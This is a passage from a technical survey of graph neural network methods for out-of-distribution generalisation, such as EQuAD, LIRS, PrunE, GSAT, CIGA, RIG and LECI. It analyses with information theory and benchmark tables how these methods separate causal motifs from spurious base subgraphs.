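SGR has the highest score in every column here, but its results varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, more than most of its leads over DIR and DisC. At b = 0.9, GSAT, the method of Miao and colleagues, scored slightly higher than SGR, with 47.3%. SGR's clearest gain is on the cycle-tree data, where it scores about 20 points higher than the plain network.

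### When the shortcut is weak

DisC and SGR both need a strong shortcut. If bases and motifs are independent, the motif is the most useful feature for the deliberately biased network to learn, and the method then steers the other network away from it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend first checking whether an ordinary model loses much accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

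Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, looked for a way to detect the shortcut regardless of how strongly it correlates with the label. Their method, EQuAD, assumes that the shortcut takes up more of the graph than the causal part. For example, a molecule's scaffold is usually larger than the functional group that determines its properties. EQuAD works in three stages.

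**Encoding.** Following the infomax principle, a GNN trains without labels to maximise the mutual information I(h_i; h_G) between a node's vector h_i and the whole graph's vector h_G, averaged over all nodes. A graph vector with limited capacity achieves the highest average by encoding what most nodes have in common, and in a house-tree graph most nodes belong to the tree.

Simple classifiers then learn to predict the label from these fixed vectors. Since the vectors mostly describe the base, the probability s that a classifier assigns to the correct label indicates how strongly the base predicts that label.

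**Decorrelation.** A new GNN trains from scratch on the true labels, with an additional loss that also compares its predictions with the probabilities s.

Yao and colleagues prove that the encoding stage captures only the shortcut if

|G_s| / |G_c| > δ_r / δ_l.

Each node's vector contains more information about its own part of the graph than about the other part, and δ_l and δ_r are the smallest and largest values of this difference. In a 25-node graph with a five-node motif, the left side is 4, so the condition holds if the largest difference is less than four times the smallest. The theorem also assumes that motif and base carry equal amounts of information. It is consistent with an experiment on Spurious-Motif data, in which a classifier trained on the infomax vectors scored less than 40% on the test set, not far above chance.

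The decorrelation stage is harder to justify. Yao and colleagues give the example of a class in which half the graphs have s = 0.9 and half have s = 0.1. The best single prediction for all of them is 0.5, which carries no information about the shortcut. Real classes are not balanced like this, so EQuAD weights each graph by (1 − s^γ)/γ, the formula of generalised cross-entropy with s in place of p. With γ = 1, 900 aligned graphs with s = 0.9 weigh 0.1 each and 100 conflicting graphs with s = 0.1 weigh 0.9 each, so each group has a total weight of 90.

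However, the example assumes the network makes the same prediction for every graph in the class. A network that still used the base could predict 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other, which would reduce the additional loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The example therefore does not explain why training should remove the base from the representation.

In practice, EQuAD does well. Yao and colleagues compared it with other methods on their Spurious-Motif graphs, all with a GIN:

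| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.4% | 62.2% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| DisC | 49.8% | 55.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| GREA | 59.3% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| EQuAD | 74.6% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 69.5% |

EQuAD leads ERM by 21 points at b = 0.33, where there is no planted shortcut, and by 20 points at b = 0.9. Both methods lose four or five points as b rises from 0.33 to 0.9. Most of EQuAD's advantage must therefore come from something other than how it handles the planted shortcut.

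On Spurious-Motif, DisC does worse than ERM except at the highest bias, as its premise would suggest. Its edge mask is also poorly suited to these graphs, because it scores each edge only from the raw features of its two nodes. These features are random, so the mask cannot use them to distinguish motif edges from base edges. On the digit graphs, it can tell edges apart by the colours and coordinates of the patches.

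EQuAD's largest gain is on "two-piece" graphs, where Chen and colleagues set the strengths of the causal correlation and the shortcut separately. With the causal correlation at 0.7 and the shortcut at 0.9, EQuAD scored 72.0%, against 42.7% for ERM and 39.4% for DisC. Because its first stage does not use labels, EQuAD can favour the causal part even when the shortcut predicts the label better.

EQuAD does use some information from the validation data. It computes several sets of infomax vectors and gives more weight to those that predict validation labels badly, on the grounds that they contain little causal information. This reasoning holds only if the shortcut is weaker in the validation data than in the training data. If it were equally strong in both, vectors that captured the shortcut perfectly would predict validation labels well, and EQuAD would give them less weight.

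### Sharpening the picture of the shortcut

*Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRS, a successor to EQuAD that changes its first two stages.

As the motif grows, infomax vectors contain more information about it. LIRS therefore uses a "biased" form of infomax, which still rewards information about the base's nodes but penalises information about the motif's nodes. The penalty requires an estimate of the motif, which LIRS takes from GSAT. LIRS applies the penalty to a graph only if removing the estimated motif lowers the predicted probability of the right label by more than a set threshold. The method is partly circular because it needs a rough estimate of the causal subgraph to learn the shortcut, and it must learn the shortcut to find the causal features.

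LIRS's other change is to EQuAD's quantifying stage, which measures bases by how well they predict the label. Suppose 60% of the houses and 60% of the cycles are attached to trees and the rest to ladders. The base then doesn't help to tell houses from cycles, so the classifier gives trees and ladders the same output. LIRS instead sorts the graphs of each class into clusters by their infomax vectors. A linear classifier learns to predict the cluster, and its probabilities replace s in the final stage. When Yao and colleagues reversed either change, accuracy fell.

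They also argue that removing the shortcut preserves more causal features than searching for causal features directly, because a method that searches can stop once it has found enough of them to fit the training data. To test this, they attached three motifs to each base graph in training and then randomly removed two of the three from correctly classified test graphs. The predicted probability changed by about 0.15 on average with LIRS and about 0.25 with GREA, so LIRS seems to depend less on any single motif.

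To test LIRS on a planted shortcut, Yao and colleagues built a two-class version of Spurious-Motif in which houses and cranes indicate one class and cycles and diamonds the other. Half of the training graphs contain both motifs of their class, and the other half contain only one, as does each test graph. At b = 0.9, LIRS scored 71.3%, compared with 69.9% for GREA, 69.8% for EQuAD and 63.8% for ERM. LIRS clearly beat ERM, but its lead over GREA and EQuAD was smaller than the variation between runs.

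### Pruning the edges that do not matter

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) do not use a shortcut model in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that selecting causal edges directly risks discarding part of the motif when some base edges also predict the label. Most base edges are only weakly related to the label and are easier to recognise as useless. Their method, PrunE, removes these edges, and they accept that some misleading ones will remain.

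PrunE scores each edge with a GNN, which sees the surrounding structure and not just the features of two nodes. It then trains on the sum of three terms:

L = L_GT + λ₁ · (share of edges kept − η)² + λ₂ · (average of |p_ij − ε| over the lowest-scoring K% of edges)

L_GT is the ordinary classification loss on the pruned graph. The second term pulls the share of edges that PrunE keeps towards η, which is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.85. The third term pushes p_ij, the probability of keeping an edge, towards a value ε close to zero for the lowest-scoring edges. This term has a small weight, λ₂, so the classification loss can still raise p_ij for an edge that is useful.

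A share of 0.75 is three times what DIR keeps on Spurious-Motif. The reasoning is that extra base edges dilute the motif, but missing motif edges may make it unrecognisable. On the GOOD-Motif data with unfamiliar base types, η = 0.5 was too low and removed parts of the motifs.

The theory behind PrunE assumes that the causal subgraph is more informative about the label than the rest of the graph. If the pruned graph lacked the causal subgraph, replacing an equally large part of it with the causal subgraph would lower the loss. This argument would fail if a shortcut predicted the label better than the causal subgraph did. PrunE therefore relies on a strong causal signal, unlike DisC, which relies on the shortcut being easy to learn.

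PrunE's best result on a planted shortcut is on GOOD-Motif's concept split, where each motif appears with a preferred base in at least 95% of the training graphs. PrunE scored 90.3% and ERM scored 81.4%. On a version of Spurious-Motif with two motifs per graph, PrunE scored 66.8% at b = 0.9 and ERM scored 56.8%, though these scores varied by four and eight points between runs.

GOOD-Motif's covariate splits have no planted link, but they show how differently these methods behave:

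| Method | Unfamiliar type of base | Larger bases |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| DisC | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| EQuAD | 67.1% | 59.7% |
| LIRS | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| PrunE | 91.5% | 66.5% |

Yao, Li and colleagues attribute the reversal between LIRS and PrunE to the size of the base. A large, complex base is hard to prune completely, but it makes the shortcut easier for infomax to capture. When the base is small, pruning is easier, but infomax vectors also contain much of the motif.

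They also checked which edges PrunE ranks lowest. With unfamiliar bases, 90% of the lower-ranked half of edges belonged to the base, and this half contained 74% of all base edges. This implies that about 61% of all edges were base edges and roughly one motif edge in eight was in the lower half. With larger bases, 98% of the lower half belonged to the base, but that half contained only 52% of all base edges, so nearly half of them ranked among the edges PrunE is more likely to keep.

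## Choosing subgraphs by the information they carry about the label

PrunE assumes that the causal subgraph is more informative about the label than the rest of the graph. Information theory defines such comparisons exactly, and several methods use its quantities directly as training objectives. The main difficulty for these methods is that a shortcut also carries information about the label, sometimes more than the causal subgraph does.

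### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y), summed over the possible values y.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it measures how much X reveals about Y:

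I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

It has the same value if X and Y trade places, and it is zero only if they are independent.

The following table describes two invented sets of 1,000 graphs. In the clean set, the label always matches the motif. In the noisy set, the label is wrong for 20% of the graphs. The base matches the label 90% of the time in both sets, even where the label is wrong, so the noisy set is an example of PIIF.

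| Label | Motif | Base | Clean set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | House | Tree | 450 | 360 |
| House | House | Ladder | 50 | 40 |
| House | Cycle | Tree | 0 | 90 |
| House | Cycle | Ladder | 0 | 10 |
| Cycle | House | Tree | 0 | 10 |
| Cycle | House | Ladder | 0 | 90 |
| Cycle | Cycle | Tree | 50 | 40 |
| Cycle | Cycle | Ladder | 450 | 360 |

Each label occurs 500 times, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Of the 500 graphs with a tree, 450 have the label "house", which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. Ladders leave the same amount, so the base carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label. The same calculation for the motif gives:

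| Information about the label, in bits | Clean set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1 | 0.278 |
| Base | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Motif and base together | 1 | 0.636 |

### The information bottleneck and GSAT

The information bottleneck is a general principle for keeping what matters for a prediction and discarding the rest. Applied to graphs, it selects the subgraph Ĝ_c (the hat marks an estimate) that maximises

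I(Ĝ_c; Y) − β · I(Ĝ_c; G).

The second term adds a penalty of β for every bit of information the subgraph contains about the original graph G, whether or not that bit helps predict the label.

In the clean set, the motif carries 1 bit of information about the label and has an entropy of 1 bit, so it scores 1 − β. Adding the base raises the entropy to 1.469 bits but adds no information about the label, so the two together score 1 − 1.469β. The base alone scores 0.531 − β. The motif alone scores highest for any β between 0 and 1.

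Miao and colleagues prove this result more generally, under two conditions. The causal subgraph must determine the label, apart from noise independent of the graph, and the subgraph must be recoverable from the label. The second condition roughly means that each label has one causal pattern. It fails on Mutag, a set of molecules in which they treat both NO2 and NH2 groups as explanations for mutagenicity.

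The noisy set violates the first condition, because the base follows the label's errors. The motif then scores 0.278 − β and the base 0.531 − β, so the base scores higher at every β. Both together score 0.636 − 1.827β, so the bottleneck selects both when β is below about 0.13 and the base alone when β is higher. Raising β shrinks the subgraph but cannot remove a shortcut that predicts the label better than the motif does.

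Mutual information between graphs is too hard to compute exactly during training. Miao and colleagues approximate it with random edge dropping in their method GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention):

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node, and a small network turns the two vectors at the ends of each edge into a probability p of keeping that edge.
2. In each training pass, GSAT keeps or drops every edge at random according to its p.
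3. The same GNN, with a different last layer, predicts the label from the thinned graph.

The loss is

L = −ln P(Y | Ĝ_c) + β · Σ [p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))], where the sum is over the edges.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Ĝ_c; Y). The second term is an upper bound on I(Ĝ_c; G), apart from a constant. It compares p with a default r, which is 0.7 on Spurious-Motif. An edge with p = 0.7 adds nothing to this term, because whether it is kept doesn't depend on the graph. Before multiplication by β, an edge that GSAT always keeps adds 0.36 and one it always drops adds 1.20.

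GSAT's loss therefore doesn't reward removing useless edges, so they stay at the default probability. All six edges of a house are kept in only 12% of passes at p = 0.7, so raising their probabilities helps the classifier. Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges, so always keeping the whole house adds only about 0.06 to the loss in a graph with 35 edges. But a base with 29 edges still has about 20 left after random dropping and is probably recognisable, so the classifier can continue to use it without adding to the loss.

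Miao and colleagues tested the parts of GSAT separately on Spurious-Motif, using a GIN:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GIN | 39.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| GSAT | 51.9% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
| GSAT without the price (β = 0) | 46.0% | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| GSAT without random dropping | 40.3% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| GSAT without either | 43.4% | 45.9% | 42.3% |

Standard deviations for the four GSAT versions range from three to ten points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Random dropping accounts for much of the gain. The information penalty seems to help at b = 0.5 and to do harm at b = 0.9, although the labels in Spurious-Motif are clean and the motif is the optimal subgraph under the theorem at every b. Training that starts by relying on the base may not reach that optimum.

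The results also depend heavily on the underlying network. With the network that Wu and colleagues used for DIR, GSAT scored 53.3% at b = 0.5. At b = 0.9 it scored 53.1%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training. With PNA, a network that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, ordinary training reached 61.4% at b = 0.9, higher than GSAT scored on either of the other two networks. Adding GSAT to PNA lowered the score to 57.0%.

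Starting GSAT from a trained GIN gave only 39.7% at b = 0.9, perhaps because that network had already learned the shortcut. IB-subgraph, an earlier method that applies the bottleneck without random dropping, scored 46.2% at the same b, about the same as GSAT with a GIN. Training it for 100 epochs on Spurious-Motif took around 40 hours.

### CIGA: agreement within a class

The bottleneck treats each graph separately. Chen and colleagues also use comparisons between graphs in CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning). The causal part should look alike across graphs of the same class, while the backgrounds vary. For example, two house graphs from different environments both contain a house, but their bases may differ.

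The first version of CIGA assumes that every causal subgraph has the same known size s_c. It maximises

I(Ĝ_c; Y), where Ĝ_c must maximise I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs no larger than s_c.

Here G̃_c is the part the same network selects from another graph with the same label. Under the size limit, any base edge in the selection replaces a motif edge and reduces the agreement. Without the limit, the whole graph would be a valid solution because it contains the motif.

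Since the size is usually unknown, the second version replaces the limit with a condition on the remainder, Ĝ_s. It maximises

I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y), with the same requirement on agreement and with I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y).

Moving base edges into the chosen part leaves less information in the remainder, so the second term pushes them out again. The inequality prevents the motif from ending up in the remainder. For the two invented sets, the sums are:

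| Chosen part | Clean set: chosen + remainder | Noisy set: chosen + remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1 + 0.531 = 1.531 | 0.278 + 0.531, violates the inequality |
| Base | 0.531 + 1, violates the inequality | 0.531 + 0.278 = 0.809 |
| Whole graph | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.636 + 0 = 0.636 |

In the clean set, the motif is the best choice. In the noisy set, the inequality forbids the correct split and the base wins.

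In practice, CIGA scores edges much as DIR does and measures agreement with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of similar examples together and pushes others apart. For a chosen part with vector h, a part from the same class with vector h⁺, and parts from other classes with vectors h_i, the loss is

−ln [ exp(φ(h, h⁺)) / (exp(φ(h, h⁺)) + Σ exp(φ(h, h_i))) ],

where φ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose there are two graphs from other classes. If h matches h⁺ and neither of the others, the loss is 0.55. If the network has selected the base, and h happens to match one of the other classes instead of h⁺, the loss is 1.55. Training therefore favours parts that recur within a class and not outside it.

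The contrastive loss differs from the formula it approximates. If we draw two graphs independently from the same class, their parts share no information once we know the label, so I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) is zero for every selection. The loss avoids this problem because it also compares graphs across classes. It measures roughly how well one graph's chosen part identifies other graphs in its class, so it is another measure of how closely that part is tied to the label.

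The complete loss for the second version is

L = ℓ_c + λ₁ · (contrastive loss) + λ₂ · ℓ_s · 1(ℓ_c ≤ ℓ_s),

where ℓ_c and ℓ_s are the prediction errors from the chosen part and from the remainder. The last term trains the remainder to predict the label only while it does worse than the chosen part. Although the second version needs no size limit in theory, Chen and colleagues kept the same fixed share of edges in both versions, 25% on the motif data. The experiments therefore test the effect of the remainder term and not whether CIGA can do without a known size.

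### What CIGA has to assume

Chen and colleagues assume that the causal factor C is at least as tightly tied to the label as the shortcut S is:

H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y).

The clean set satisfies this assumption, since the left side is 0 bits and the right side is 0.469. In the noisy set the left side is 0.722, so the assumption fails. Two graphs with the same label in the noisy set share a base in 82% of cases but a motif in only 68%, so the contrastive loss also favours the base, and both versions of CIGA select the shortcut.

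The assumed inequality is an inexact test of which part is more informative. If each class had two equally common motifs, H(C|Y) would be 1 bit and the assumption would fail, although the motif would still determine the label. A network could still reach full agreement by giving both motifs of a class the same vector. Chen and colleagues derive I(C;Y) ≥ I(S;Y) from their assumption, but this step is valid only if C varies at least as much overall as S. The mutual information condition is closer to what CIGA needs.

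### CIGA's results on planted shortcuts

SPMotif-Struc satisfies the assumption, since its motifs determine the labels. The accuracies there, with standard deviations, were:

| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5% ± 3.5 | 55.5% ± 4.8 | 49.6% ± 4.6 |
| Contrastive learning on whole graphs (CNC) | 70.4% ± 2.6 | 66.8% ± 9.4 | 50.3% ± 10.7 |
| CIGA, first version | 71.1% ± 3.6 | 63.2% ± 9.6 | 51.8% ± 7.3 |
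| CIGA, second version | 77.3% ± 9.1 | 69.3% ± 3.1 | 63.4% ± 7.4 |

At b = 0.9, the second version beats ERM by 14 points, while the first is hardly better than ERM, so the remainder term is essential when the shortcut is strong. But the second version's lead is larger without a planted shortcut, at 18 points, and its accuracy falls by 14 points as the bias grows, while ERM's falls by 10. Much of its advantage probably comes from focusing on part of a graph when the test graphs are larger, rather than from resisting the shortcut.

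The pattern is similar on SPMotif-Mixed, where the node features provide a second shortcut:

| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% ± 4.3 | 49.3% ± 8.2 | 41.4% ± 3.3 |
| ASAP pooling | 66.9% ± 15.0 | 59.8% ± 6.8 | 50.5% ± 4.9 |
| CIGA, first version | 74.4% ± 1.9 | 64.5% ± 8.2 | 49.0% ± 9.9 |
| CIGA, second version | 72.4% ± 4.8 | 70.8% ± 7.5 | 54.3% ± 5.4 |

CIGA's second version again outperforms ERM throughout, but at b = 0.9 it is less than four points ahead of ASAP, which has no objective aimed at shortcuts.

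In a later paper, Chen and colleagues tested what happens on the two-piece graphs when the assumption fails. With a causal correlation of 0.8 and a shortcut correlation of 0.6, the first version of CIGA scored 84.0%, GSAT 80.5% and ERM 77.3%. With a causal correlation of 0.7 and a shortcut correlation of 0.9, CIGA fell to 43.6%, GSAT to 36.6% and ERM to 42.7%. The paper's own method, GALA, fixes this weakness by comparing graphs that a shortcut-prone model classifies correctly with those it misclassifies.

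Chen and colleagues also tested CIGA on graphs made from the same two-class coloured MNIST as in the gradient starvation experiments, where colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A classifier that uses only colour scores 10% on the test set. In the original experiments, CIGA's second version scored 44.9%, much higher than ERM's 14.0% but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

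### RIG: separating shared from unique information

The second version of CIGA rewards all the information that the remainder has about the label. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, object that only part of it belongs there. They use partial information decomposition, which *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) had applied to biased datasets more generally. It divides the information that two sources jointly carry about a target into four parts: redundant information, which both sources have, the unique information of each source, and synergistic information, which appears only when the sources are combined. For the two invented sets, this gives:

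| Information about the label, in bits | Clean set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Unique to the motif | 0.469 | 0 |
| Unique to the base | 0 | 0.253 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0.105 |
| Total | 1 | 0.636 |

The motif has no unique information about the label in the noisy set because the base, read with some errors, predicts the label equally well. Someone who saw only the bases and deliberately misread one in eight would be right 80% of the time, as often as someone who used the motifs.

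Halder and colleagues prove that under FIIF, as in the clean set, the shortcut never has unique information about the label. A remainder that does have some must therefore contain part of the motif, and CIGA rewards this. Under PIIF, the shortcut may know more about the label than the causal part does, so CIGA's inequality can rule out the correct split. Their method, RIG (Redundancy-guided Invariant Graph learning), drops the inequality and maximises

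I(Ĝ_c; Y) + Red(Y : Ĝ_c, Ĝ_s),

where Red is the redundant information. It also keeps the contrastive comparison from GALA.

RIG cannot compute the redundancy directly, so it alternates between two steps after a short warm-up. In the first step, it freezes the network that splits the graphs and trains two encoders, one for each part, to produce the same vector. The vector from the remainder must also predict the label, so it should contain only information present in both parts. In the second step, RIG freezes these encoders and trains the split. The loss in this step doesn't keep the two vectors equal, so only the frozen encoder limits how much unique information the remainder can contribute.

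In the clean set, the new objective does not need CIGA's inequality, because choosing the motif gives 1.531 bits and choosing the base only 1.062. In the noisy set, the motif gives 0.556 bits and the base 0.809, so redundancy alone would still wrongly select the base. Protecting against a strong shortcut therefore requires GALA's comparison.

The experiments on two-piece graphs agree with this:

| Causal correlation | Shortcut | ERM | CIGA, second version | GALA | RIG |
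|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 74.6% | 70.7% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.1% | 38.6% | 64.4% | 65.6% |

RIG and GALA score far higher than the other methods when the shortcut is stronger, but they differ by less than 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. When Halder and colleagues left out the step that estimates redundancy, RIG's accuracy in the third row fell only from 77.8% to 77.0%. On the coloured digits, RIG and GALA both scored about 69%. CIGA's second version did much worse in these tests than in the original ones. It scored 22.6% on the digits, and its results varied widely between runs.

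Rewarding redundancy may also encourage a method to split the motif between the chosen part and the remainder. If a network can recognise a house from either half, then putting one half in each part gives 1 bit of information in the chosen part and 1 bit of redundancy. The total of 2 bits is more than the 1.531 for the correct split. The second version of CIGA has the same weakness. In the third row's setting, Halder and colleagues also measured how well the remainder alone predicts the label. Its predictions were right for 56.8% of the test graphs with RIG and for 33.3%, the level of guessing, with GALA. If the bases in the test set carry no information about the label, RIG must be leaving pieces of the motif in the remainder.

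## When the causal subgraph can be identified at all

In the noisy set of the previous section, the base predicts the label better than the motif does, and no objective computed only from the counts of motifs, bases and labels can determine which of the two causes the label. Data from several environments can be used to determine this, because the causal part's link to the label stays the same across environments while the shortcut's link changes.

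### What environment labels make possible

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the two-class coloured digits used in several experiments above. Ordinary training (ERM) on these images produces a classifier that relies on colour, because colour predicts the pooled labels better than the digit does. The digit disagrees with the label in 25% of the images in both training environments, while the colour disagrees in 10% of one and 20% of the other. Anyone who knows which environment each image came from can see that only the digit's error rate is constant.

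Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. If labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction from colour is ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second. The best prediction from the digit is ±0.5 in both, so the digit passes the test and colour fails it. Searching for such a representation directly is a difficult nested optimisation, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation, IRMv1, which minimises

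Σ [R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²], summed over the environments e.

Φ is the network's score, R^e is the loss in environment e, and w is a factor that rescales the score. If rescaling would lower the loss in some environment, the score is not the best possible there, and the penalty is positive. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies of 66.4% for IRM, 14.5% for ERM and 72.1% for a network trained on the digit alone, on a test set where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time.

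Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the approximation can fail on an equally simple problem. The digit is now wrong in 10% of cases, and colour is wrong in 20% and 25%. The squared-error losses are:

| Predictor | First environment | Second environment | Test, colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
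| Digit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest training loss among those with no IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row uses colour even more than ERM does, but rescaling its score would not lower the loss in either environment. Adding more environments of this kind would not reveal this, because with the digit's error rate fixed, the slope is a linear function of colour's error rate, and a slope that is zero at two rates is zero at every rate. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on such images, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

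Two further limits concern the data. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the only predictor that met the zero-slope condition exactly was one that always outputs zero. According to their summary of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), when environments barely overlap, a network can in effect memorise the training environments and reach a nearly optimal value of the IRMv1 objective, yet do no better than ERM in distant environments.

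V-REx, a variant of risk extrapolation, penalises differences in the loss itself by adding the variance of R^e across environments to the average loss, much as DIR does with backgrounds. The penalty applies to a rule that uses only colour, whose error rates in the first example are 10% and 20%, but not to the digit rule, whose error rate is 25% in both environments. It also applies to the misleading predictor in the table, whose training losses are 0.15 and 0.17. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses the two conditions together on this problem. Requiring equal losses is too strict if the labels are noisier in one environment than in another. If one laboratory's assays are less reliable, even a perfect causal rule will have a higher loss on that laboratory's data.

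Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest loss over a set of groups. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution to a worst-case objective of this kind is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. If the groups are the two coloured-digit environments, colour is wrong in at most 20% of cases under any weighting and the digit in 25%, so the classifier still favours colour. Group DRO can help more if some groups consist of conflicting examples, because it can then raise their weight, but someone must first annotate the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested group DRO on recognising smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut. The lowest accuracy over the test environments was 47.6% for ERM, 58.1% for group DRO and 75.0% for IRM. Group DRO and IRM both used gender labels.

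### LECI: environment labels on graphs

None of these three methods uses the fact that the shortcut is a separate part of the graph. LECI (label and environment causal independence), which Gui and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, does:

1. A selector network samples edges for the candidate causal subgraph Ĝ_c. The rest of the graph is Ĝ_s.
2. A classifier predicts the label from Ĝ_c.
3. One discriminator tries to guess the environment from Ĝ_c, and another tries to guess the label from Ĝ_s.
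4. The selector receives the discriminators' gradients with the sign reversed, so it learns to make both of them fail.

The first discriminator pushes base edges out of the candidate subgraph, and the second pulls motif edges into it. If the base correlates with the label, even a correct remainder partly predicts the label, so the second discriminator cannot fail completely. LECI must therefore prioritize independence from the environment. Gui and colleagues prove that the two criteria, with this priority, recover exactly the causal subgraph under both FIIF and PIIF.

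They tested LECI on their own benchmarks and on CFP-Motif, a new dataset in which the motif (FIIF) or the label (PIIF) determines the size of the base with probability 0.9. The test graphs in CFP-Motif also have a type of base that doesn't appear in the training graphs.

| Test | ERM | IRM | V-REx | LECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, unfamiliar bases | 60.9% | 64.9% | 61.6% | 84.6% |
| GOOD-Motif, larger bases | 56.6% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 71.4% |
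| Digit graphs, new colours | 26.6% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 51.8% |
| CFP-Motif, FIIF | 37.2% | 44.3% | 34.8% | 77.7% |
| CFP-Motif, PIIF | 62.5% | 68.3% | 63.3% | 69.4% |

LECI leads by a wide margin in every row except the last, where it is one point ahead of IRM and both vary by more than seven points between runs. The two criteria also have to be used together. On larger bases, the selector and classifier alone scored 65.2%. Adding only the environment discriminator lowered this to 38.7%, and adding only the label discriminator lowered it to 53.6%.

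LECI assumes that the causal subgraph is independent of the environment, which *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* describes as stronger than the usual assumption that only the shortcut part shifts. If one laboratory tests twice as many NO2 compounds as another, the NO2 group helps identify the laboratory, so LECI penalises the selector for choosing it. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection earlier to methods that match the distribution of features across environments. *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality* (2024) disputes that environments and labels are independent in real data. It also questions whether the causal subgraph always has the same meaning, since irony or context can change the label of a sentence.

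### Two-piece graphs

Chen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, ask what is possible without environment labels. They use a deliberately simple family, two-piece graphs, which they adapted from the digit-and-colour problem of Kamath and colleagues. A program generates each graph as follows:

1. Draw the label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Pick a causal piece. It indicates the wrong label with probability α.
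3. Pick a shortcut piece. It indicates the wrong label with probability β_e, which depends on the environment e.
4. Join the two pieces at random.

The pair (α, β_e) describes an environment. The rate α is the same in every environment, and the shortcut follows the label even when the label is wrong, so this is a PIIF setting.

These graphs also fall outside LECI's guarantee, because its proof assumes that every part outside the causal subgraph is associated with the environment. Each of the two shortcut pieces occurs in half of the graphs in every environment, whatever β_e is, so a discriminator cannot predict the environment from the shortcut piece alone. The shortcut piece is associated with the environment only in combination with the label or the causal piece. The causal piece and the shortcut piece therefore each pass LECI's first criterion on their own, and the second criterion favours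 whichever predicts the label better. IRM does not have this problem, because it compares how the label depends on the piece across environments.

Suppose there are two environments, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), with equally many graphs:

| | Causal piece wrong | Shortcut piece wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 20% | 10% |
| Second environment | 20% | 30% |
| Pooled | 20% | 20% |

With environment labels, the causal piece is easy to find because only its error rate is constant. Without them, the two pieces can't be told apart. Suppose their roles were reversed, so that the second piece was wrong 20% of the time in both environments and the first was wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The pooled data would have exactly the same distribution. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore give the same answer whichever piece is causal, so it is wrong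 in one of the two situations, even with a larger dataset or a better network.

Recombination cannot supply the missing information either. If the split mistakes the shortcut for the causal piece, recombination preserves the shortcut's link to the label and breaks the causal one. Chen and colleagues work through this case for pooled data with the rates (0.25, 0.15), meaning that the causal piece is wrong about the label in 25% of graphs and the shortcut in 15%. Since the two labels are equally common, a causal piece from a random graph is wrong half the time, and the new graphs have the rates (0.5, 0.15).

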